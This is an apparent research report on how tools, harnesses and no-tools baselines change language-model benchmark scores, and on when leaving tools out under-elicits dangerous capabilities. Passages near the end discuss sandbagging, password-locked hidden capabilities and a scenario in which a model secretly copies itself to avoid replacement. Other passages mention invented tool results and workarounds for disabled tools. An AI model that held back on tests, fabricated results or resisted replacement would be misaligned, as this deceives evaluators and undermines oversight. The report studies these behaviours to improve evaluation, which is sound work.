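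The count of lost questions includes runs that broke down for technical reasons, so not every loss is a failure of reasoning. Some runs in OpenClaw also seem to have pursued wrong approaches at length. Qwen's wrong answers there used 11.9 times as many tokens on average as its right ones, compared with 2.2 times for direct answers, though the token records for the harnesses are incomplete. When Zhou and colleagues rescored the saved answers with a stricter rule that accepts only a clearly marked final answer, Qwen's score on another benchmark, IMO-AnswerBench, fell by 4 points in OpenCode, while its direct score did not change.

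The harnesses may also change how much reasoning a model does. On the 30 problems of the AIME 26 mathematics competition, Qwen wrote 24.6% fewer tokens in OpenCode than when prompted directly, and it scored lower. All setups had the same limit on each response, but the amount of reasoning still differed because an agent can give many responses or stop early.

### Taking the tools out of a harness

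A harness differs from a direct answer in more than its tools, so Zhou and colleagues also removed only the tools from two of the harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. They tested Qwen and Kimi this way on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 26. Removing the tools lowered average accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark in ZeroClaw, but raised it in three of the four in OpenCode.

Whether tools lowered Kimi's score in OpenCode depends on how the attempts are counted. Kimi attempted each of the 30 AIME problems four times with tools and four times without. Without tools, it answered correctly on 116 of 120 attempts, solving 29 problems every time and never solving the remaining one. With tools, it answered correctly on only 104, but its 16 failures were spread over problems that it solved on other attempts, so it solved all 30 at least once.

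So a user who asks once would do better without the tools, while a user who can try four times and recognise a correct answer would do slightly better with them. The second advantage comes from a single problem, which Kimi may have solved by luck. The first is better supported, by a difference of 12 correct attempts, although the four attempts at each problem are not independent.

Zhou and colleagues warn that this comparison changes the prompt as well as the tools. They removed the tools by deleting their descriptions and the related instructions. In OpenCode, these cover a shell, file operations, web retrieval, task lists and the loading of skills. ZeroClaw's list is longer and includes scheduling, version control and weather. Much of this is irrelevant to a competition problem, and a model may reason better without reading it. The 12 extra correct answers could come from the shorter prompt,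 the absence of the tools, or both. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need another run that keeps the descriptions but blocks the calls, or one that replaces the descriptions with irrelevant text of the same length.

Adding skills, which are written instructions, seldom helped either. Zhou and colleagues kept the tools in place and gave the same models in the same harnesses access to one of two skill libraries. Average accuracy rose in only 2 of 16 comparisons, both with Qwen. Unread instructions don't explain this, because Kimi in ZeroClaw opened the main file of the mathematics library on every GPQA-Diamond attempt and its accuracy still fell.

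Most of the 16 comparisons paired a library with tasks it was not written for, which weakens the result as evidence against skills. Eight used the general library, whose 17 skills cover matters such as documents, design and web development and are of little use in a mathematics competition or a science test. Another four applied the mathematics library to GPQA-Diamond. Only four tested mathematical instructions on a mathematics competition.

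In a third experiment, Qwen could keep notes from earlier attempts at AIME problems. It kept them for one problem, kept them for the whole test, or carried them over from the previous year's competition. In all three cases, the notes raised its score in OpenCode and lowered it in the other two harnesses. All nine combinations of harness and note-keeping scored below the 89.2% that Qwen got by answering directly.

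### Separating the costs of tool use

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to divide the effect of tools into parts. They call the loss of accuracy from the machinery of calling tools the "tool-use tax". They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini under four main conditions, each of which adds one component:

- The model reasons step by step in text.
- The prompt switches to the format used for tool calls, but there is no tool.
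- The model can call tools, but a dummy returns nothing useful.
- The tools work.

If $A_{\text{text}}$, $A_{\text{format}}$, $A_{\text{dummy}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the accuracies in these conditions, the total effect is

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{text}} = (A_{\text{format}} - A_{\text{text}}) + (A_{\text{dummy}} - A_{\text{format}}) + (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{dummy}})$$

The three brackets measure the score lost to the format, the score lost to the calling protocol and the score gained by running the tool. The experiment used 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a calculator as the tool. It also used a set of HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several passages, with search and reading tools. Each question appeared in its original form and in four versions with added distractions, such as a sentence about another person selling similar goods. The table gives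 averages over all five versions, in percentage points.

| Test and model | Format | Protocol | Running the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
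| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

In every row, the model scored higher with the real tool than with the dummy, but still lower than in text. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model scored 85.4% in text, 30.6% with the dummy calculator and 52.1% with the real one. The real calculator mostly recovered answers that the model already got right in text. Of the 673 cases that this model got right with the real calculator and wrong with the dummy, it also solved 603 (90%) in text. The share was 94% and 95% for the other two models, but only 56% for GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, where searching can supply facts that a model lacks.

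This is a useful way to divide up the effect, but the prompts probably account for much of the tax on GSM8K. The text prompt told the model to think step by step before answering. The prompt for the working calculator told it to use the calculator for all arithmetic, "do NOT compute in your head", and give only a brief explanation after the answer. The agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 calls per problem, although these problems usually take several steps. So the comparison is partly between a model that reasons at length and one whose instructions discourage that.

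The dummy makes this worse if the model is also told not to calculate in its head, because a calculator that returns nothing useful then leaves it no permitted way to find the answer. Part of the 54-point "protocol" loss then comes from obeying that instruction without a working calculator. The gain from running the tool is overstated by the same amount, because $A_{\text{dummy}}$ is added in one bracket and subtracted in the other. It cancels out of the total, so the total is unaffected.

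In a further test that points to a similar difficulty, the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer to the whole problem, whatever the model entered. Both Qwen models then did slightly better than in text, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, compared with 90.7% in text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute such failures to how models use the tool's output, but a model that enters an intermediate step and receives the final answer has good reason to keep calculating. GPT-4.1-mini did worst (76.4%) on the version of the problems where it made the most calls.

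The added distractions seem to matter less than the paper suggests. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues present the gap as a weakness of tool use when the input contains misleading material, but it also appears on the original GSM8K problems, which have no distractions, at least with these prompts. On those problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% in text and 75.4% with the calculator, and Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% and 51.2%. These gaps are larger than the averages in the table.

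### Choosing a mode for each question

Whether tools help depends partly on the kind of question. *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared a chemistry agent that had an improved set of tools with the same language models without tools. The agent did better on specialised tasks, such as predicting how to synthesise a compound, but not on general, exam-style questions. *ChemToolAgent* (2024), another version of the same paper, reports that most errors on the specialised tasks came from the tools, while reasoning mistakes were more common on general questions. If a benchmark mixed the two kinds of question, its average result would depend mainly on the proportion of each.

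The best result may therefore require choosing between text and tools for each question. Let $b$ be the number of questions a model solves both with and without tools, $n$ the number it solves only without them, and $t$ the number it solves only with them. The two scores are $b + n$ and $b + t$. The usual comparison reports only their difference, $t - n$, but a model that always chose the right mode would solve $b + n + t$. In the spreadsheet example, the agent solved 30 tasks in text and 60 with the shell and the skill. If only 20 tasks were in both groups, an agent that always chose the right mode would solve 70, and the reported gain of 30 would consist of 40 tasks gained and 10 lost.

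A real chooser has to decide without knowing the answer. If it picks the better mode in a fraction $q$ of the cases where the modes differ, it solves $b + q(n + t)$ questions. It beats working in text only when

$$q > \frac{n}{n + t}$$

For Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, this means choosing correctly in more than 58% of the cases where ZeroClaw and the direct answer differ. The threshold is 71% for OpenCode and 82% for OpenClaw. Zhou and colleagues therefore say that anyone who wants to use the extra solutions has to test how accurately a system chooses and how many tokens it uses.

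Even these thresholds assume that one mode really is better for each question. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a question in each mode. In single runs, exactly one mode will succeed half the time, and no chooser can predict which. The sum $b + n + t$ counts this luck as ability. Repeated attempts in each mode would show which questions consistently favour tools. An evaluator should also compare the combined result of two modes with the result of the same number of attempts in one.

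Zhang, Xiong and colleagues partly tested decisions made question by question. They trained a small classifier that acts when the agent is about to submit an answer, and accepts the answer or makes the agent take another step with its tools. On held-out GSM8K problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Accuracy rose to 74.9% with prompts that also told the model to reason in words before calling the calculator again, which fits the suspicion that the original instructions had suppressed useful reasoning. The method closed about three quarters of the gap between answering with tools and answering in text for this model, but only 23% for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The classifier could not send a question back to be answered in text, and all three models would have scored higher by answering all of these problems that way.

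## How does the baseline change between bare prompting, a code interpreter and a shell?

"No tools" and "with tools" each cover several conditions, and an evaluator has to pick one as the baseline. In bare prompting, the model receives the task as text and answers in text. Two other conditions give the model a code interpreter or a shell.

| Condition | What the model can do | What it gets back | Failures this can remove |
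|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompting | Write text | Nothing | None |
| Code interpreter | Also run code | Printed results and error messages | Arithmetic slips, untested code |
| Shell | Also search folders, create files, run and install programs, perhaps use the internet | The output of each command, including the contents of files | Unread files, missing programs, untested output files |

### One task in all three conditions

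Suppose a company has a data file of 10,000 orders. Each row gives a quantity, a unit price and a total, and one total is wrong. Row 7,316 has 14 units at £23.50, which makes £329, but the total is listed as £392. The task is to find the error and deliver a corrected Excel spreadsheet. The grader opens the spreadsheet and checks that this total is correct and nothing else has changed.

In bare prompting, the evaluator must paste the whole file into the prompt. At 25 tokens a row, that is 250,000 tokens, which may be more than the model can accept. If the file fits, the model still has to do 10,000 multiplications in text. Even if it gets 99.9% of them right, its chance of making no errors is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%, and it will wrongly flag about ten correct rows.

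The model scores zero whether or not it finds the row, because it cannot produce a spreadsheet file. It may know to multiply quantity by price in every row and list the rows where the result differs from the total, but a model with no idea how to begin would also score zero. To learn whether it knows the method, the evaluator could ask the model to describe it, or to write a program that the evaluator then runs.

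With a code interpreter, the multiplications take a few lines of Python. The first attempt might fail because the prices contain pound signs, but the model can use the error message to fix the code, and the second attempt prints the number of the faulty row. Saving the result is less certain, because the interpreter may lack the library for writing Excel files, or the harness may return only printed text and discard any files. In either case the score is still zero, although the model has found and corrected the error.

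With a shell, the model can install the missing library, save the spreadsheet, open it again and check that exactly one cell differs from the original. It can also look around the folder, where it might find a note saying that large orders get a 10% discount, so some totals that look wrong are right. The model may still fail because it never opens the note or misreads it. But the evaluator can learn more about the model from that failure, because fewer outside obstacles could have caused it.

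Python can list folders and start other programs, so a code interpreter with access to the whole machine can do nearly everything a shell can. An evaluator therefore has to report which files, programs and network connections the model could reach, as well as the name of the tool.

### The same models with and without a computer

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares bare prompting with a shell on non-programming tasks. In the shell condition, seven models worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with Python, some scientific libraries and internet access. They could run commands, edit files and declare the task finished. None had extra training for this set-up. The table shows how each model's score changed, in percentage points, from answering directly to working in the sandbox.

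| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
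| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The paper's largest gains, written as "+15.5%" and "+14.4%", are also percentage points. Qwen3-Coder went from 26.0% to 41.5% in mathematics, a relative increase of about 60%. DeepSeek went from 60.3% to 74.7% in following instructions, a relative increase of 24%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that strong models benefit consistently and weaker ones do not. Only Claude and DeepSeek improved in all six areas, and GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine. At one point, the paper also defines strong models as those that do better in the sandbox, which makes part of the conclusion true by definition. Some gains are too small to mean much, such as the 1.1 points in chemistry, or five questions out of 450.

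Qwen3-Coder counts as a strong model and Qwen3-4B as a weak one, but in bare prompting Qwen3-4B led in mathematics, 46.0% to 26.0%. In the sandbox, Qwen3-Coder led 41.5% to 32.5%. The same reversal happened in chemistry. Someone who used the bare scores to choose between these two models for work on a computer would pick the wrong one.

The sandbox helped for different reasons in different areas. In mathematics, the models other than Qwen3-4B used 43% of their turns for computation, often to check a solution numerically. In one chemistry task, a model had only the names of some compounds, so it installed Java and downloaded a program that turns them into molecular structures. One instruction task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a script to count characters and compare words, found that its first draft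 failed both checks, and then searched through combinations until some passed. With bare prompting, it would have had no reliable way to test its draft.

Qwen3-4B made little use of the computer. It took 23.7 turns per task on average, compared with 12.6 for the other models, but fewer than 3% of its turns involved files and fewer than 3% involved computation.

The comparison controls the token budget fairly well. Except on the long documents, a whole sandbox run, including everything the computer returned, had the same token limit as a single direct answer. But Qwen3-Coder used about 2,500 tokens per mathematics problem when it answered directly and 10,400 in the sandbox, so some of its 15.5-point gain may come from working longer. Kimi gained 4.2 points while using fewer tokens in the sandbox than when it answered directly.

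With internet access, a model could look up answers to published problems, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues reworded the problems and checked a sample of runs by hand. They also changed the prompt for the sandbox, urging the models to compute with programs instead of in words. The table therefore shows the combined effect of a computer with internet access and instructions to use it.

Where the evaluator puts the input can matter more than whether the model has a shell. The long-document test uses document sets that average about 100,000 tokens. Claude scored 60.5% when it answered directly with the documents in the prompt, and 61.8% in the sandbox with the documents stored as files. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues kept the sandbox but put the documents back in the prompt, Claude scored 11.9%. DeepSeek fell to 16.8% after the same change. The whole run was limited to about 131,000 tokens,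 so the documents may have left too little room to work. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the documents in the prompt and 66.8% with files.

Reinforcement learning turned the sandbox from a disadvantage into an advantage for Qwen3-4B in mathematics. The researchers trained the model on general reading tasks, with the reading material stored as files in the sandbox. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in the sandbox and from 46.0% to 51.0% in bare prompting. The researchers also trained a second copy on the same data in text alone, a control that most studies lack. That copy reached 48.5% in bare prompting, so in this case training with tools led to the better no-tools score. Without tools, the sandbox-trained version scored higher than the text-only version in five of the six areas. For Qwen3-Coder, each version scored higher in three areas.

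### The same tools through a different interface

Two evaluators can give a model identical tools and still get different scores if they require different formats for requesting a tool. Usually the model writes a structured call in JSON, a strict data format in which a misplaced bracket can make the call unreadable. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) tested a simpler format, in which the model writes "yes" or "no" beside each tool in a list. Across ten models, the share of correct choices rose from 69.1% to 87.5%.

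*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. In one scenario, the model reads a message from a customer of a music venue and decides which of seven tools, such as a list of upcoming events, would help with the reply. Accuracy averaged 62.3% with the yes-or-no list and 47.4% with structured calls. The list did better for 11 of the 14 models, but the size of the gap varied widely.

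| Model | Yes-or-no list (%) | Structured calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.9 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.3 | 82.1 |

Mistral 7B has no built-in support for structured calls, and all 320 of its attempts ended in errors. If an evaluator offered the model a calculator this way, the calculator would appear to add nothing, but only because the model could not call it. An evaluator who used only the yes-or-no list would make a similar mistake about Gemini.

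The average gap of 14.9 points is less certain than the differences between models. Somma and colleagues count a condition as 0% if at least 70 of its 80 attempts failed with errors. This rule is sensible but affects only the structured side, and without it the gap shrinks to 10.4 points. They suspect that Claude's low score is related to how their software connected to the model. They also work for the company whose platform ran the tests. The yes-or-no prompt gives the model a line for its thinking and makes it consider every tool in turn, so part of the gain may come from these features rather than the absence of JSON. The models only had to choose tools, not supply inputs or use results, so the effect on a long task could be larger or smaller.

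The harness also determines what a model can remember, which can change its score enormously even if the harness adds no tool for running code or looking things up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games where the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

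| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely reported figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. At maximum effort, they cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

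OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra.

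The two organisations disagree about which harness should count. OpenAI recommends evaluating its models with the settings its own products use, because it trains the models to work with them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because every company's model gets the same simple interface, and because it thinks a truly general system should cope with those conditions. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but tests with the product settings better predict what a customer will get.

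Many readers compared scores across the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had printed the same comparison itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both harnesses.

### Ways of taking a tool away

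Removing the tools from a working agent leaves the rest of the harness in place, so the result is not bare prompting. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that one model scored 57.7 when it answered alone, 62.2 inside an agent framework with every tool disabled, and 74.6 with the tools on. The tools therefore add 16.9 points over the first baseline and 12.4 over the second, though both are "no tools" baselines. The framework itself added 4.5 points, but only 1.2 after training meant to make the model forget the material in the test. After that training, the tools added 22.8 points.

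Evaluators also differ in how they remove the tools themselves. The cleanest way is to delete the tool's description from the model's input, leaving no mention of the tool. *PRIOR* (2026) does this with an image-enlarging tool and a code tool, and keeps the questions, sampling settings and scoring the same. It averages the difference over all 6,431 questions, including those on which the model never calls a tool, so it measures the effect of offering the tools. Deleting a description still shortens the prompt, which was the problem with the OpenCode experiment in the previous section. It also doesn't remove any habit the model has of writing code.

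Some no-tools baselines forbid the tools in the prompt, so the model still reads about them. *AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide when to use a search engine or a code interpreter. For the version without tools, the researchers changed the standing instructions to say that the model "must not invoke the Wikipedia search tool" or use Python for calculation. The model's score fell from 43.2% to 22.5% on the HotpotQA search questions, but only from 88.5% to 83.7% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

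The score for following instructions on IFEval fell from 51.0% to 34.0%. Search is of little use on that test. Code could help with instructions about word counts, but in another experiment, pushing the model to use tools on those instructions lowered the IFEval score to 44.4%. So the new prompt probably caused some of the 17-point loss. It also seems to have made the model write much less. On one set of search questions, answers averaged about 1,500 tokens with tools and 100 without. The two versions therefore differ in how much the model reasons as well as in which tools it can call.

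A prohibition on tool calls works only if the model follows it. If the harness still runs forbidden calls, a model that makes them is not being tested without tools. If the harness ignores the calls, the model may wait for a result that never comes or make one up. Yin and colleagues found that an instruction to use only the tools provided hardly reduced such made-up results.

Wei and colleagues also argue that their training improved the model's reasoning in text, since the trained model beat the starting model even without tools, by 83.7% to 18.6% on GSM8K. But 18.6% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and a model of the same size in *Knowing When to Ask* scored 91.6% before any tool training. Wei and colleagues counted only exact matches, so the starting model may have lost many marks for writing correct answers in the wrong form.

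The harness can also make tool calls impossible. In the run without the image tool described earlier, Kim and colleagues prevented the model from producing the tags that begin and end a call, so it could not make failed calls or invent results from them. They blocked the tags during training as well as in the test, so their agent could adapt. If an evaluator blocked them only in the test, the model might have to break off in the middle of a plan that depended on the tool.

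In a long conversation, earlier tool calls stay in the record even if the evaluator removes the tool for the next question. *When Tools Get in the Way* tests the effect of this history separately. It gives a model an unneeded tool and asks the same question in a fresh conversation and after an exchange in which the model used that tool. An ablation that reuses old conversations mixes the effect of tool access with the effect of earlier tool use.

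Removing a tool from the harness may not remove the ability it provides. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise on computer security tasks in which government testing bodies from several countries ran into this problem. Two models normally had one tool for shell commands and another for Python. The testers disabled one tool at a time, but the shell and Python both stayed on the machine, and the prompt still mentioned both tools.

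Success rates fell only slightly. The models found simple workarounds, such as running Python from the shell or sending shell commands from a Python script. They also kept trying to call the missing tool, probably because the prompt mentioned it. On one set of tasks, however, removing the Python tool raised token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An evaluator who looked only at the success rates would conclude that the Python tool was nearly useless, although the models could still run Python from the shell.

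Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests delete Python from the machine or stop it from running shell commands. To measure what the shell adds in the spreadsheet task, an evaluator would likewise have to stop the interpreter from installing libraries and starting other programs. Otherwise the model could do the whole task through Python, and the shell would seem to add nothing.

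## When is leaving out tools under-elicitation?

An AI developer may argue that a model needs no special safeguards because it cannot cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability safety case. The argument relies on low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities, so it fails if those tests understate what the model can do. Testing without tools can understate this, because someone who misuses the model can add the tools that the evaluator left out.

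The argument that such a test under-elicits the model has five steps:

1. A capability assessment asks what an agent could do in some particular use.
2. In that use, the agent will have tools.
3. The model can use those tools well enough to do better with them than without them.
4. A test without tools will therefore tend to give a score below what the agent can reach in that use.
5. A low score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is unable to do the task.

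How weak the evidence is depends on how often a capable agent would fail the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an agent can or cannot break into a certain kind of computer network. An agent that cannot do it fails the test 99% of the time. An agent that can do it with a shell fails 80% of the time when the evaluator takes the shell away. If the agent fails, the probability that it really is unable is

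$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.55$$

Failing the test without the shell raises the probability that the agent is incapable only from 50% to 55%. If the agent had kept the shell, and capable agents with the shell failed just 10% of the time, a failure would have raised that probability to 91%. A pass without the shell would be far more informative than a failure, because it would make the agent 95% likely to be capable.

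### When the model uses its tools badly

The argument assumes that the model can use its tools well, but some models can't. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks that let them inspect images with tools. Some models called a tool and then ignored the result. Others used the result but planned their calls poorly. Most of the overall gain in accuracy came from a minority of cases that had neither fault.

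Reasoning can also stop a model from using a tool it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that tried to do a calculation in its own reasoning, confidently gave a wrong answer and never called the code tool. The model called the tool correctly when its reasoning was switched off. In another case, the model reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. These are selected examples of failure, so they don't show how common the problem is.

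If a model uses its tools badly, it can score lower with tools than without them, as several results earlier in the report show. The evaluator can guard against this by running both tests and keeping the better result. Training may also correct poor tool use. It turned the interpreter from a disadvantage into an advantage for the 30-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it in the same way, so the evaluator of an open model has to consider how well the model could learn to use tools as well as how well it uses them now.

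When a model makes good use of an agent set-up, testing it with direct questions can miss nearly all of its ability. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 1 of 300 logic puzzles when it had to answer directly. Working as an agent, it could check its progress and correct course, and it solved 9 of the 30 puzzles it attempted, none of which it had solved directly.

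With extended thinking switched on, the agent set-up raised the same model's score from 28.6% to 33.3% on a set of 84 puzzles, a gain of four puzzles. The paper concludes that depth of reasoning and repeated attempts as an agent are "two distinct axes of capability". But the gain was much smaller than without extended thinking, which suggests that the two overlap and that long reasoning seems to supply much of what the agent set-up did before. The two comparisons use different sets of puzzles, so this is uncertain too.

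### What official guidance asks for

Shah and colleagues say that elicitation should look for the score a model could probably reach with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They give three reasons for doing this. An attacker who has the weights can easily remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Someone may discover a new technique after release, when it is too late to add safeguards. Elicitation also helps check that nobody has altered the model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous capability.

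In one case, researchers improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold by adding tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. This shows that testing a model without these techniques can greatly understate what it can do, but not how much of the gain came from the tools. The ratio also makes the gain sound larger than it is, because a score with a maximum of 100% can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or lower.

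The definition doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough. Shah and colleagues point out that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. They think it is probably too cautious, and a poor use of resources, for an evaluator to aim to put in more effort than any likely attacker. They describe the right amount as an open question.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, treats tools as part of elicitation. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet among elicitation techniques. Others include better prompts, choosing the best of several answers, and placing the model in a harness that guides it through repeated attempts. By this standard, an evaluator who leaves out tools omits part of the elicitation and needs a reason to do so.

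The protocol also asks evaluators to set an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and make sure the agent uses its tools appropriately, so simply adding a tool is not enough. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have, though this figure also covers many techniques besides tools.

AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford, which gives evaluators a partial guide to when to stop. They could report several scores, each for a stated kind of user. The no-tools score may be the right one for a novice who only types questions into a chatbot that has no tools. To represent a criminal group with programmers, evaluators should give the agent at least a shell and a harness that suits it.

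The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a way to estimate the effect of elicitation that nobody has done yet. METR measured how much its own improvements to agents raised their scores, and used the result to predict how a newly tested model would do after more work. It measured the improvements on a separate set of tasks because it had developed its harness on the main set and could have tuned the harness to those tasks. METR calls the resulting estimates "very approximate". They can show that a low score leaves little margin, but they don't replace testing the model with the tools it will have.

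### Tools that arrive after the test

The problem is harder with an agent that can find and install skills or programs after its release. Suppose an agent fails a test in March because it cannot read the files of a specialised engineering program. In June, somebody publishes a skill with a script that converts those files. The agent can now do the task, although its weights have not changed.

In the notation of the first section, let $R_{\text{test}}$ be the range of prompts, tools and budgets that the evaluator tried, and $R_{\text{later}}$ the range available to users a year later. If everything in the first range is still available, then for the same weights and grader

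$$R_{\text{test}} \subseteq R_{\text{later}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{R_{\text{test}}} f \;\le\; \max_{R_{\text{later}}} f$$

The best available performance can therefore rise after the test but cannot fall. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that tests elicitation techniques, people have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

An evaluator can account for some of the tools that become available later by letting the agent look for tools during the test, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues did in their sandbox. This measures the agent's ability to acquire tools, and the result should go out of date more slowly than one based on a fixed list. A shell with internet access also lets a capable model write simple tools, so later additions may matter less. The test still misses tools that nobody has written yet and private tools that an attacker might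 have.

The developer can also limit the deployed agent to the conditions it was tested under. A company that runs the agent on its own servers can restrict it to an approved list of skills and test it again whenever the list changes. The company can't do this once it has published the weights, because users can then build their own harness.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that moving from a bare model to an agent changes more than the list of tools. They criticise testing safety by describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do, because this assumes that the answers carry over to an agent built on the same model. But the agent receives different inputs, can take different actions, gets responses from its environment, and works through a harness that structures its reasoning.

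In one example, the questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent would instead receive a fire-safety policy, a list of files, messages about lunch, and an email that mentions the new version. It would have to work out for itself what the email meant.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young write about propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, and explicitly leave out assessments of capability. They also say that their arguments and evidence are preliminary. Still, the same differences could affect a capability test in either direction. A bare prompt lowers the score by removing the agent's means of acting, but it may also raise the score by including facts that a real agent would have to find among hundreds of irrelevant messages. If it includes those facts, the model can look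 more capable than the agent built on it.

### Failing and holding back

A model may also score low because it does not try to succeed, which researchers often call sandbagging. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed if it tried, unless the background conditions were unfavourable. In under-elicitation, the evaluator has created unfavourable conditions, whereas a sandbagging model doesn't try even though the conditions may be fine. A developer could also train a model to fail certain tests, which is the kind of tampering that Shah and colleagues want elicitation to detect.

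*The Elicitation Game* studies hidden capabilities by training models to perform a task only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then apply elicitation techniques without the password and see whether the capability returns. Because they know the model has the capability, they can attribute a failure to the technique. With an ordinary model, it is usually impossible to tell whether the technique failed or the capability was missing.

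Adding tools helps distinguish missing tools from sandbagging only when the score rises. If a model fails a data task in text but succeeds with an interpreter, the lack of an interpreter likely explains the first failure. If it fails both times, it may be sandbagging, bad at using the interpreter, or unable to do the task. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging needs other evidence, such as whether fine-tuning on a few correct solutions suddenly produces a high score.

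### When a test should leave tools out

A no-tools test is appropriate when the question is how well the model performs without tools. The clearest case is a product that offers no tools, such as a chatbot that can only write text. The test should use the product's own prompt and token budget. For a safety assessment, the evaluator also has to be confident that users cannot connect the model to tools themselves.

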